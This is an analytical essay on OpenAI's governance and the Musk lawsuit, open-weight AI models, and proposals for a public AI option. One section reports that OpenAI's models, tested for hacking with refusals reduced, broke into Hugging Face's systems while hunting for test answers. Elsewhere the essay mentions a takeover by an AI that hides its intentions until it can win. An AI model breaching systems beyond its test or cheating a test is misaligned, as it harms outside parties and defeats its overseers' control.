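Altman next proposed to end the non-profit's control. According to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025), the non-profit would have given up control of the company in exchange for a large block of shares. OpenAI abandoned that plan in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In a letter to California's attorney general that month, OpenAI (2025) promised that the non-profit would keep control of the company, which would become a public benefit corporation with the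 same mission.

OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. Investors exchanged their capped profits for ordinary shares. The non-profit received 26% of the company and Microsoft 27%, though both stakes have since fallen below 25%. With only a minority stake, the non-profit controls the company through its right to appoint directors. A future board could in theory dismiss the chief executive again, but Axios judged this extremely unlikely because Altman now had a much tighter hold on the board.

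### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk founded a competing company, xAI, in 2023 and sued OpenAI the following February. His complaint alleged that the founders had agreed that OpenAI would be a non-profit developing AGI for humanity's benefit, and that it would open-source its technology unless safety required otherwise and not keep it secret for commercial reasons.

OpenAI answered the open-source claim with Musk's correspondence. It wrote in March 2024 that the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI" and that Musk knew this, having agreed in 2016 that it need not share the science. It answered the non-profit claim by arguing that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a non-profit forever and that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) accused him of using press attacks, harassing lawsuits and a "sham bid" for its assets to help his company overtake it.

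The emails seem to me to favour OpenAI on open source and to be less clear about the non-profit.

Musk created a for-profit company in 2017, and a year later he told OpenAI to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it". But when the talks collapsed, he objected in writing to paying for somebody else's start-up, and Altman responded by praising the non-profit. A donor could reasonably have taken that response as reassurance, but whether it amounted to a legal commitment is a separate question. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring immediately and indicated that the case would depend on whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, a binding duty to use money for a particular charitable purpose (Fortune, 2025).

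Only two of Musk's 26 original claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, reached trial, according to Tech Brew (2026). Openness now came up mostly in descriptions of the charity. Musk's lawyer told jurors that its mission had been "the safe, open development of artificial intelligence". OpenAI's lawyer told them they were there because Musk "didn't get his way". Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it’s not OK to ‘loot a charity’* reported that Musk wanted $150 billion in damages for OpenAI's charitable arm, a return to non-profit status, and the removal of Altman and Brockman as officers. These remedies would have changed who governed OpenAI without releasing any model to the public.

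On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury's verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding (Michigan Public, 2026). OpenAI had argued that any harm to Musk occurred before certain cut-off dates, which The American Bazaar gives as 5 August 2021 for the first count and somewhat later for the other two. The jurors did not explain their reasoning, but OpenAI had announced its profit-making arm more than two years before the earliest of those dates, and Musk had read the announcement.

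The jury "did not rule on the merits" of the complaint that OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose (Fortune, 2026). It also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped with a breach or whether Musk's attempts to hire away OpenAI's staff should count against him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The verdict therefore does not show that OpenAI kept its promises or that Musk would have won if he had sued earlier.

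Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, 2026). *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reported on 26 May that his lawyers were preparing the appeal and described a possible second phase of the trial.

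### Intentions and the power to change them

Altman testified that the founders did not think any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". Sutskever and Brockman made a similar point to Musk in 2017, warning that he might keep control "despite current intent to the contrary". This principle is sound and applies equally to Altman.

It applies to Sutskever and Brockman too. In the September 2017 email they admitted letting the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They had not pressed Musk about control because "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" Both men cared enough about the danger to risk the whole deal over it, yet the prospect of equity had kept them quiet for weeks. The following January, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI should try its best to remain a non-profit, since "our fiduciary duty should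 be to humanity". At the trial he disclosed that his stake in the company was worth about $30 billion. He may have been sincere on both occasions, since OpenAI did need more money than donors would give. But the public had no say in whether that was a good enough reason to change the plan.

OpenAI's leaders wrote most of the rules meant to restrain them and could usually rewrite them. OpenAI was supposed to benefit humanity, but members of the public could not sue to enforce that purpose. Musk could sue as a donor, but he owned a competitor, had once sought control of OpenAI for himself, and waited too long to sue. State attorneys general oversee charities on the public's behalf. California's declined to join Musk's case, but OpenAI kept its non-profit in control after talking to two attorneys general. This suggests that officials with legal authority over the company had more effect than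 its founding promises or its best-known donor.

Even they protected only the non-profit's right to decide, and gave no one outside OpenAI an AI to keep if its directors decided badly. Only people who had downloaded something OpenAI had already released, such as the weights of GPT-2, had that kind of protection.

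## Do open-weight models keep power from concentrating?

Open weights come closest to what OpenAI's founders promised in 2015, since anyone who downloads a model can keep it whatever its developer later decides. OpenAI meant to supply such AI itself, but the strongest open-weight models now come mostly from Chinese companies, chiefly Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, reports that most Chinese labs publish their weights. By March 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen models.

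How much independence this gives people depends on how good the models are. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale. In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's scale, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, compared with 140.8 for gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model from the previous August.

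Two government bodies have made similar comparisons. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and CAISI, an American government testing centre, assessed GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. The table also includes two results from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page.

| Who measured it | Ability | Open models | Lag behind closed models |
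|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall | The best available | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | The best since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | Overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, 2025 | Cyber | Releases from January to September | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

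AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed. Epoch AI's later figure is near the top of AISI's new range but was measured on a different scale, so it is hard to tell which way the gap is moving. These comparisons also cover only closed models that outsiders could test, and the models that OpenAI and Anthropic keep to themselves are probably further ahead.

### The letter of July 2026

In July 2026 Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Kimi K3 triggered the industry's response, an open letter dated 24 July and titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*.

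The signers argued that open weights strengthen competition because many organisations can adapt and sell advanced models without training one from scratch. They expected this to lower prices and also to create rivalry among suppliers of chips, cloud services and applications. They also argued that open weights keep customers from depending on a single provider. A business that runs a model on its own machines can control its data and keep whatever it builds.

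They argued that defenders need models with "comparable capabilities" because attackers already use advanced AI. Outsiders can examine an open model for weaknesses, whereas a closed one may fail in ways they cannot detect. They also wrote that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They admitted that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they did not think this justified a ban.

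The argument that open weights reduce dependence is the strongest of these, because people who have a copy of a model can run it without relying on its developer. The argument that open weights help defenders conflicts with the measurements, because if attackers get hold of the best closed models, defenders with open weights will have models that are several months older.

Twenty-five companies and organisations signed the letter at its launch, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face. OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend, and the letter had 235 signers by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory to decline.

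OpenAI's signature was a surprise because two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described both companies warning Washington about powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson said then that the company saw open source as part of "democratizing access", but within a national framework, which OpenAI had not spelled out. The letter asked the government for restraint and for more spending on computing for researchers and start-ups. It did not commit any signer to releasing a model, so OpenAI and Google could sign it and keep their best models closed.

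Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips, and every additional model creates demand for them, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, and cheap open ones could cut their margins as both prepare to go public. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, had warned of regulatory capture, meaning safety rules that protect the largest companies from competitors. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show whether open weights are dangerous.

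### Anthropic's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good.

His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build AI stronger than America's and use it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. Publishing the weights makes no difference to that danger, and the worst model might be one that a laboratory trains in secret for the Chinese army. His second fear is that AI will be misused in cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open weights may well be riskier than closed models in this respect, because developers can't monitor or withdraw them. But he saw no use in banning American businesses from running them, since legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

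Amodei wanted the United States to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. He also wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). He thought distillation let Chinese laboratories come within a few months of the American frontier with far fewer chips, but not overtake it. The letter's signers had defended distillation as a widely used technique, though they accepted that the law should deal with unlawful copying.

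He agreed with the letter about access and customers' control, and about competition for at least some uses. He disputed its claims about defence. In biology, for example, he thought an attack might take little time to prepare and a defence might take several years. He wanted tests to answer such questions.

Amodei did not say what should happen to an open-weight model that failed testing. If a closed model fails, the company can add safeguards and then sell it. Anyone with an open model's weights can remove its safeguards, so a strict test would have to judge the model without them, and the most capable open models might never pass. Amodei mentioned research that might make open models safer, which could help some pass. Alexander, in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, found the statement ambiguous because Anthropic had praised only open models without dangerous capabilities, and the industry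 expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Anthropic can truthfully say that it opposes banning open weights as a category and still support a rule that would block the strongest open models.

### OpenAI's models against Hugging Face

On 16 July, eight days before the letter, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The following week, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities with their usual refusals reduced, and they broke into Hugging Face while searching for the answers to the test.

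Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms that the company used an open-weight model in its defence. Its security team had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which meant showing real attack commands to an AI. The team first tried frontier models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. The team then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days. None of the attacker's data left the company's systems.

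Fortune (2026) and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported that Hugging Face also used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to detect the attack, but Hugging Face mentions using it only for the analysis afterward.

Hugging Face concluded that defenders should have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an incident occurs. It added that this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further in a comment that OpenAI published, saying the incident proved that AI safety needs "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". OpenAI mainly concluded that security and safety must keep pace with capabilities. It admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which helps security teams use its models for defence.

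Delangue said that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the organisation SaferAI, called this overstated, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He said a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

The incident partly supports Altman's 2015 claim that other AIs could help contain one that went wrong, because a weaker model that the defender controlled was useful against stronger ones. But GLM-5.2 only had to interpret a log, not overpower the stronger models, and the intruders were trying to get test answers rather than cause lasting damage. Hugging Face also has more AI expertise than almost any other potential victim.

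OpenAI's trusted access programme could prevent defenders' requests from being blocked, even without open weights. But OpenAI decides which defenders qualify, so a company under attack from OpenAI's models would need OpenAI's permission to use them in its defence.

### Evidence of misuse

Most of the evidence on misuse comes from tests of what open models can do. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, the hardest of which were meant for people with ten or more years of experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

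AISI also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step exercise that it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Averaged over ten runs, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a closed model from February, through step 11 and then stalled. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-protected real one should be harder to attack. But AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models and thought it had probably underestimated them slightly. Their safeguards hardly interfered with the tests.

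CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could find ways to exploit software flaws after the software's maker had published a fix but before users had received it.

A case from South Korea suggests that criminals are already using such models. In a joint report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party describe how intruders breached several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions within days in late September and early October. The committees cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The case does not show how much open weights mattered, since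 the attacker might have managed with a hosted model, though its provider could then have cut off access.

The committees concluded that it was no longer safe to assume Chinese models were six months behind in cybersecurity. They cited an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, a closed model that its maker had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That lag is only slightly shorter than six months. A steady lag is now less reassuring mainly because closed models can do more harm than before, and open models will match them after the same interval.

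### Running a model and training the next one

No study seems to have measured whether open weights have made the AI market less concentrated. That would require knowing how much of the world's AI work each developer's models do, and many downloaded copies run where nobody counts them. The House committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere. They found that Chinese open-weight models were widely used across the American economy but hard to track. DoorDash was also among the later signers on Microsoft's copy of the letter.

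Prices are the best available evidence of competition. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task at list prices and the closed Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight, cost $0.28, against $12.50 for the older Opus 4.5. A company selling closed models will struggle to charge a high price for abilities that customers can get elsewhere for much less, but it can still charge a high price for its newest abilities until an open model matches them.

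The low prices may not last. The House committees say leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses with state support. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that widespread use of Chinese AI creates a dependence that gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage. This is a real concern for anyone who needs regular updates, but the dependence is weaker than with a hosted service, because Z.ai cannot take GLM-5.2 back from people who have downloaded it.

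People who have the weights also need computers that can run them. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to Forkast. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone fill 744 gigabytes and would need ten 80-gigabyte chips, while gpt-oss-120b needs only one. Storing GLM-5.2's parameters at half a byte each would cut the number to five, with some loss of quality. A university or a medium-sized company can afford that many chips, but most households cannot. Households can run smaller models, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

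Power also depends on how many copies of a model someone can run. A company with ten suitable chips might run a few tasks at a time, while the owner of a large data centre can run thousands of copies at once, whether for research or for an attack. Publishing the weights gives both the same model but doesn't change this difference.

Training a new model takes far more compute still. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, and that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, roughly eleven times as many. Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored almost as well, 148 against 150. If the estimates are roughly right, following the leaders takes much less compute than leading, perhaps partly because of distillation. That allows more companies to stay close behind, though it doesn't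 make them equal to the leaders. Even the smaller training run took far more compute than nearly anyone who downloads the model has.

Open weights therefore protect people from some forms of concentrated power better than from others. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model doesn't have to worry about a provider raising prices or cutting off access. But a six-month-old model running on a few chips competes poorly with the newest one running in a data centre, so it provides little of the balance of power that OpenAI's founders hoped for.

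### Alexander's case for waiting

Alexander's reason for not seeking a ban yet does not depend on open weights being safe. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argues that the public resents the burden of preventing a disaster but reacts strongly, perhaps too strongly, once a small one has happened. He concludes that safety campaigners should save their efforts for dangers whose first warning would come too late. He includes a takeover by superintelligent AI among these, because such an AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to win.

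He thinks criminal hacking is different. It might do billions of dollars of damage, but governments would step in long before the internet collapsed. He makes a similar argument about bioterrorism, which has rarely worked, with a median of zero deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times deadlier, and he expects governments to ban everything after the first AI-assisted anthrax mailing that kills two people.

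Alexander himself raises the weakest point in his argument. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the time AI makes attacks slightly more dangerous and the time it makes them far more dangerous. Suppose attempts occur at random, once every two years on average, and AI takes one year to go from doubling their deadliness to multiplying it by a thousand. The chance of no attempt that year, and so no warning, is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. Alexander replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone might be enough of a warning. With four attempts a year, the chance of no warning would be only about 2%, so his argument depends heavily on how quickly attempts become more frequent.

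A missed warning is more serious with open weights because nobody can recall them. If the first attack came after someone had published a model of the more dangerous kind, a ban could prevent further releases but not remove the copies already out. An American ban would not bind Chinese developers either. Amodei accepted that testing would have to be global and include China to be effective.

### What the United States restricts

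As of late November 2026, the United States has not banned open-weight models. On 3 June, President Trump signed an executive order requiring a framework for testing advanced models before release. In August, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the review that followed is voluntary and exempts open models. Officials told companies at the time that they were considering extending it to open weights, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026).

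The US government has treated Chinese models as a separate question of access and public purchasing. In mid-October, Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that the government had not put any developer on the Entity List over distillation. American firms need a licence to export to companies on that list, which already included Z.ai. The House committees now recommend building an American alternative, tracking which models organisations run, and penalising illicit copying.

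The firmest restrictions apply to compute. In mid-November the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote use of advanced American chips (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Chinese companies had been able to rent such chips in other countries without importing them. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify their end users, and chip sales for five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, need additional licences, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026).

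Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls work only at certain stages, and this rule targets one of them. But the companies it is meant to slow down also supply most of the strongest open-weight models. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* reported in November that the government and American competitors were clamping down on methods these companies had long relied on. If the pressure works, people outside the leading laboratories will have weaker models to download, unless American companies publish stronger ones. OpenAI and Google have signed a letter in favour of open weights, but they still keep their best models closed.

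## What is a public option for AI, and how would it limit private power?

A public option is a service that a public body runs alongside competing private companies. In the United States, for example, anyone can send a parcel through the Postal Service at a published price, and UPS and FedEx are free to offer something faster or more convenient. But they cannot charge much more for an ordinary delivery, because customers would take their parcels to the post office.

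A public option for AI would apply the same idea to models. A government agency would build or run models and offer them to everyone, so people could use AI without relying on companies for open weights or hosted access. In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* (2024), security expert Bruce Schneier argued that publicly funded models would leave room for private ones but set "a baseline of price, quality, and ethical development practices" for companies to match or beat.

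Simple arithmetic shows how the baseline would work. Suppose a small law office would pay up to $30 a month for the best private model and up to $20 for a weaker public one. If the public model costs $5, the office comes out $15 ahead by using it, so the private company can charge at most $15 before the office switches. In general, the most the company can charge is

*V* − (*U* − *c*)

where *V* is what the private model is worth to the customer, *U* what the public model is worth and *c* the public model's price. The office saves money even if it never uses the public service. Privacy works the same way. If the public service keeps conversations away from advertisers and the office values that at $4 a month, the company must offer the same protection or cut its price to $11.

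The effect depends heavily on the public model's quality. If the model were worth only $8 to the office, the company could charge $27. If rival companies had already pushed the price down to $12, the public model would not change it. Cheap open-weight models have supplied much of this competition in 2026, so a public option might not lower prices much today.

The Public AI Network (2024), a non-profit coalition that supports a public option, argued in a white paper that AI companies offer low prices now to win users, and will raise them or cut quality once customers find it hard to leave. It pointed to Apple, which takes 30% of sales in its App Store. On this view, a public option is a kind of insurance that a government would have to pay for well before anyone knew whether it was needed.

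### How the proposal developed

Schneier first made the case with the data scientist Nathan Sanders in *On the Need for an AI Public Option* (Schneier and Sanders, 2023), published in the magazine Foreign Policy. They pointed out that a single training run for a competitive language model cost upwards of $100 million in computing at the time, which a government could afford but very few companies could. They wanted Congress to develop its own AI as well as regulate companies' AI.

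Schneier and Sanders rejected two cheaper alternatives. The government could license models from companies, but it would then learn little about how the companies had trained them and have no control over the training. Or it could leave the job to non-profits, which they thought were too exposed to market pressure and changes of leadership, citing OpenAI as an example.

According to Schneier's 2024 essay, a public agency would have to decide whether to train on copyrighted work, who gets access when computing power runs short, and who may use the models for policing or medicine. Companies already make these decisions for their own models. Under a public option, the decisions for at least one set of models would be open to public debate.

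In September 2024 the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy centre, published *The National Security Case for Public AI* by Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor, and Alex Pascal, a former White House official (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024). The paper was a response to an article in which Altman had said there were only two possible futures, one with AI led by the United States and its allies and one with authoritarian AI.

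Sitaraman and Pascal were mainly concerned with the government as a customer. If it depends on a few AI companies for defence, those companies can raise their prices or refuse to help. Their example of refusal was Musk, who had withheld his Starlink satellite service from a Ukrainian military operation. A government with its own AI could do the work itself when companies' offers were poor, and Sitaraman and Pascal expected this possibility alone to make contractors more careful about prices and deadlines. This would be true even if the public never got to use the government's AI, so their public option is narrower than Schneier's.

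Sitaraman and Pascal also proposed rules for private companies, modelled on the regulation of railways and other utilities. American law once banned railways from owning the coal companies whose goods they carried, because a railway that owned a coal company could overcharge rival coal companies for transport. They suggested separating chipmakers, cloud providers and model developers in the same way, and requiring each to serve all customers on equal terms. These rules would limit private power more directly than a public model would, and a government could adopt them without building its own AI systems.

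The Public AI Network's white paper credits Schneier and Sanders with coining the phrase "public AI". It sets three conditions: access is free or at cost, the public has ultimate control, and the service is permanent. Permanence was the main addition. The network argued that people had spent billions of hours building communities on Twitter and Reddit as if they were public spaces, before the owners closed them off for profit. A public AI service would need funding and legal protection to keep the same thing from happening to it.

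The columnist Ezra Klein took the idea to a much larger audience in the New York Times on 31 May 2026. *A Public Agenda for AI* (2026), a summary that Anthropic's Claude wrote and a blogger posted, lists Klein's proposals. He wanted a publicly controlled frontier model, cheap computing for universities and public agencies, new public datasets, and AI that helps citizens deal with government services. He also wanted the government to guarantee a market for AI that solves public problems, as it did for Covid vaccines in Operation Warp Speed. Under that last proposal, the government would pay private companies to do the work, which is closer to the buying approach that Schneier and Sanders had found inadequate, although Klein also wanted a public model.

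### Computing power, data, models and services

These proposals would have the government supply different things, and each leaves its users dependent on somebody else for the rest.

| What the government supplies | An example | What users still need |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Empire AI, a centre shared by universities in New York | Data, and the skill to train a model |
| Data | The Protein Data Bank, which AI researchers used to predict protein structures | Computing power to train on it |
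| A model | Apertus, from Switzerland | Computers to run it on |
| A finished service | A public chatbot | Nothing, as long as the government keeps it running |

Only a finished service would directly protect ordinary people from a private company's prices. The other three mainly help people who build AI, which increases the number of companies and universities that can compete.

If the public sector supplies only one layer of AI, private companies can profit from the next. The Public AI Network observed that public bodies with a model but no computers to run it on have to publish the weights if they want anyone to use it. Private companies then earn money by hosting the model, while its makers still depend on outside funding.

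Existing American programmes have a similar weakness. The National AI Research Resource, a federal pilot that gives researchers access to computing, relies on the leading AI companies to contribute some of it. A contractor developed and operates the Defense Department's platform for building AI, which runs on a private cloud. Sitaraman and Pascal therefore did not consider these programmes fully public, and wanted the government to own data centres. Schneier and Sanders had thought that chips, data centres and consumer applications could all stay private. Their plan is cheaper, but the public option could then be renting its computing from a cloud company that sold competing AI.

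### One public provider or many equal holders

Supporters of a public option share the fear of concentrated private power that OpenAI's founders had in 2015, but they propose a different remedy. They want to add one large provider that voters can, at least in principle, control through their government, rather than have many holders of equally strong AI.

A government chatbot limits a company's power as a seller by giving customers an alternative, although its users have no more AI of their own than ChatGPT users do. It does much less to limit the power a company gets from owning the strongest AI. If OpenAI or Anthropic keeps its best model for internal use, that model has no customers who could switch to a cheap public chatbot, so the chatbot would not restrain what the company does with the model.

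To restrain such a company, a government would need AI about as strong as the company's, or the legal power to inspect its activities and stop them. Sitaraman and Pascal came close to saying this when they argued that public employees should be able to build frontier models for safety research. They also thought that if a superintelligence appeared, public officials in a classified facility should deal with it first, because companies would be tempted to release it too soon.

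Glenn Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure and previously worked on government supercomputers, rejected this in *A critique of the call for public AI*. He wrote that companies training frontier models guard them at least as well as classified data centres are guarded, and that nobody he knew in the industry planned to release a superintelligence as soon as it was switched on. The first claim is harder to defend now that OpenAI's models have broken into Hugging Face's systems, during a test in July 2026, though that does not show that a government laboratory would have contained them.

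A government-run frontier laboratory also brings back Musk's fear of a dictator getting hold of advanced AI. Even an elected government, unlike a company, already has an army and police.

### Staying a year behind

The cost of a public option depends mostly on how good its models have to be. In *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 now would cost about 8 cents a year from now.

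| Time since the performance level cost $1 per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 53 cents |
| 6 months | 28 cents |
| 1 year | 8 cents |
| 2 years | 0.6 cents |

A public provider that stayed a year behind the frontier could run its service fairly cheaply. A year later, a billion tasks that cost $1 billion at the frontier would cost about $77 million. Last year's best model is probably good enough to help with a tax form or a school essay.

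But the public provider would struggle to undercut private companies this way, because their costs at that level fall too. The economist Alex Tabarrok made this point about open-weight models in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026). He thought open models threatened frontier companies less than they appeared to, because those companies also keep releasing cheaper models that match their older ones. A public provider would face the same competition, but it could still stop companies from charging far more than their costs, such as 50 cents for something that cost them 8.

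The provider would also have to keep replacing its models. Epoch's estimate follows the cheapest way to reach a given score at each date, which is usually a newer model. A government that trained one model and kept running it would gain only from cheaper computing. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the price of thought is falling six times as fast as the price of computing. If that figure compares compound rates, a task that cost $1 on the old model would still cost about 65 cents after a year. To get down to 8 cents, the government would have to train an efficient new model or adopt someone else's open weights.

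The rate of decline also varies widely around the average. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science at about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents, a roughly 725-fold fall, compared with about 47-fold over 18 months at the average rate of 13-fold a year. The 13-fold estimate comes from five benchmarks in mathematics, hard sciences and games of skill, and, as TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) noted, it does not measure average prices. Nobody has shown that the cost of good advice about housing benefits falls as fast.

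These figures are for running an existing model. Training frontier models has become far more expensive. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to operate.

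Government plans have been much smaller. In January 2023 a task force that Congress had created recommended spending $2.6 billion on AI computing and data for researchers. Anthropic now spends that much in just over three weeks. The Energy Department's proposed AI programme, which Sitaraman and Pascal describe as a step in the right direction, came with a request for $455 million.

Anthropic's spending presumably includes running its models for customers, so a public laboratory with fewer users would need less money. It could also save on training by following the leaders, as Moonshot seems to have done. But part of Moonshot's saving may have come from distillation, and an American public laboratory could hardly copy companies' models while its government was trying to stop Chinese firms from doing the same.

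A one-year lag therefore makes Schneier's version of the public option look affordable, at least for everyday uses. Klein's version, which needs a frontier model, would require a budget comparable to those of the leading companies, and it would have to grow as theirs did.

### Could a government do it well?

Staffing a public option may be harder than funding it. Lockwood considered staffing the biggest obstacle and was scathing about the hope in the Vanderbilt paper that public employees would be "more affordable" and driven by the mission. He wrote that a government would have to pay its AI experts more than the president earns to compete with industry, and that good people would also leave if the work was slow and bureaucratic. The companies can afford to outbid a public agency. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic earned about $14 million in revenue per employee and OpenAI about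 $6.5 million.

Sitaraman and Pascal replied to this kind of doubt by citing the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme, the internet and Operation Warp Speed. Lockwood answered that the government has been a great innovator when there was no commercial interest in doing the work. Nobody was making money from going to the moon. Warp Speed is an exception, since drug companies sell vaccines, but the government paid private companies to develop and make them. That makes it better evidence for Klein's guaranteed market than for a government laboratory.

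Lockwood preferred partnerships between government and companies. The Energy Department's national laboratories have worked this way for decades. Contractors run labs such as Oak Ridge, and companies such as IBM build the supercomputers. He thought Sitaraman and Pascal had ignored this record because they were thinking of defence contracts. Partnership seems a reasonable compromise if the government owns the machines and the model, because it can then replace a contractor that performs badly, which it cannot do when it only rents a company's model.

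A week after Klein's article, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, published a reply by Jeremy Nighohossian, *The government has no business in AI* (2026). Nighohossian argued that a government AI would be obsolete before it was finished. His evidence included Healthcare.gov, the health insurance website that failed at launch despite years of preparation. Sitaraman and Pascal had used the same failure to argue the opposite, that the government suffers when it contracts out technical work instead of employing its own experts. The failure is evidence that governments can badly mismanage software, but it does not settle whether they should hire more experts or stay out of AI.

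Schneier and Sanders accepted that public AI might improve more slowly and be of lower quality, but they thought wider access would be worth it. That tradeoff makes sense if the public service stays a year behind private ones, but at three or four years behind it would have few users and set no useful standard.

A public data centre would also depend on the annual budget, and Lockwood asked what would happen to it when Congress failed to pass one. If a one-gigawatt centre cost $38 billion and had to justify that cost over five years, each idle day would waste about $21 million, and a two-week shutdown nearly $300 million. The harm to users would be greater than these figures show, because a school or clinic that loses its AI for two weeks will probably buy a private subscription and keep it.

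### Would it push out private suppliers?

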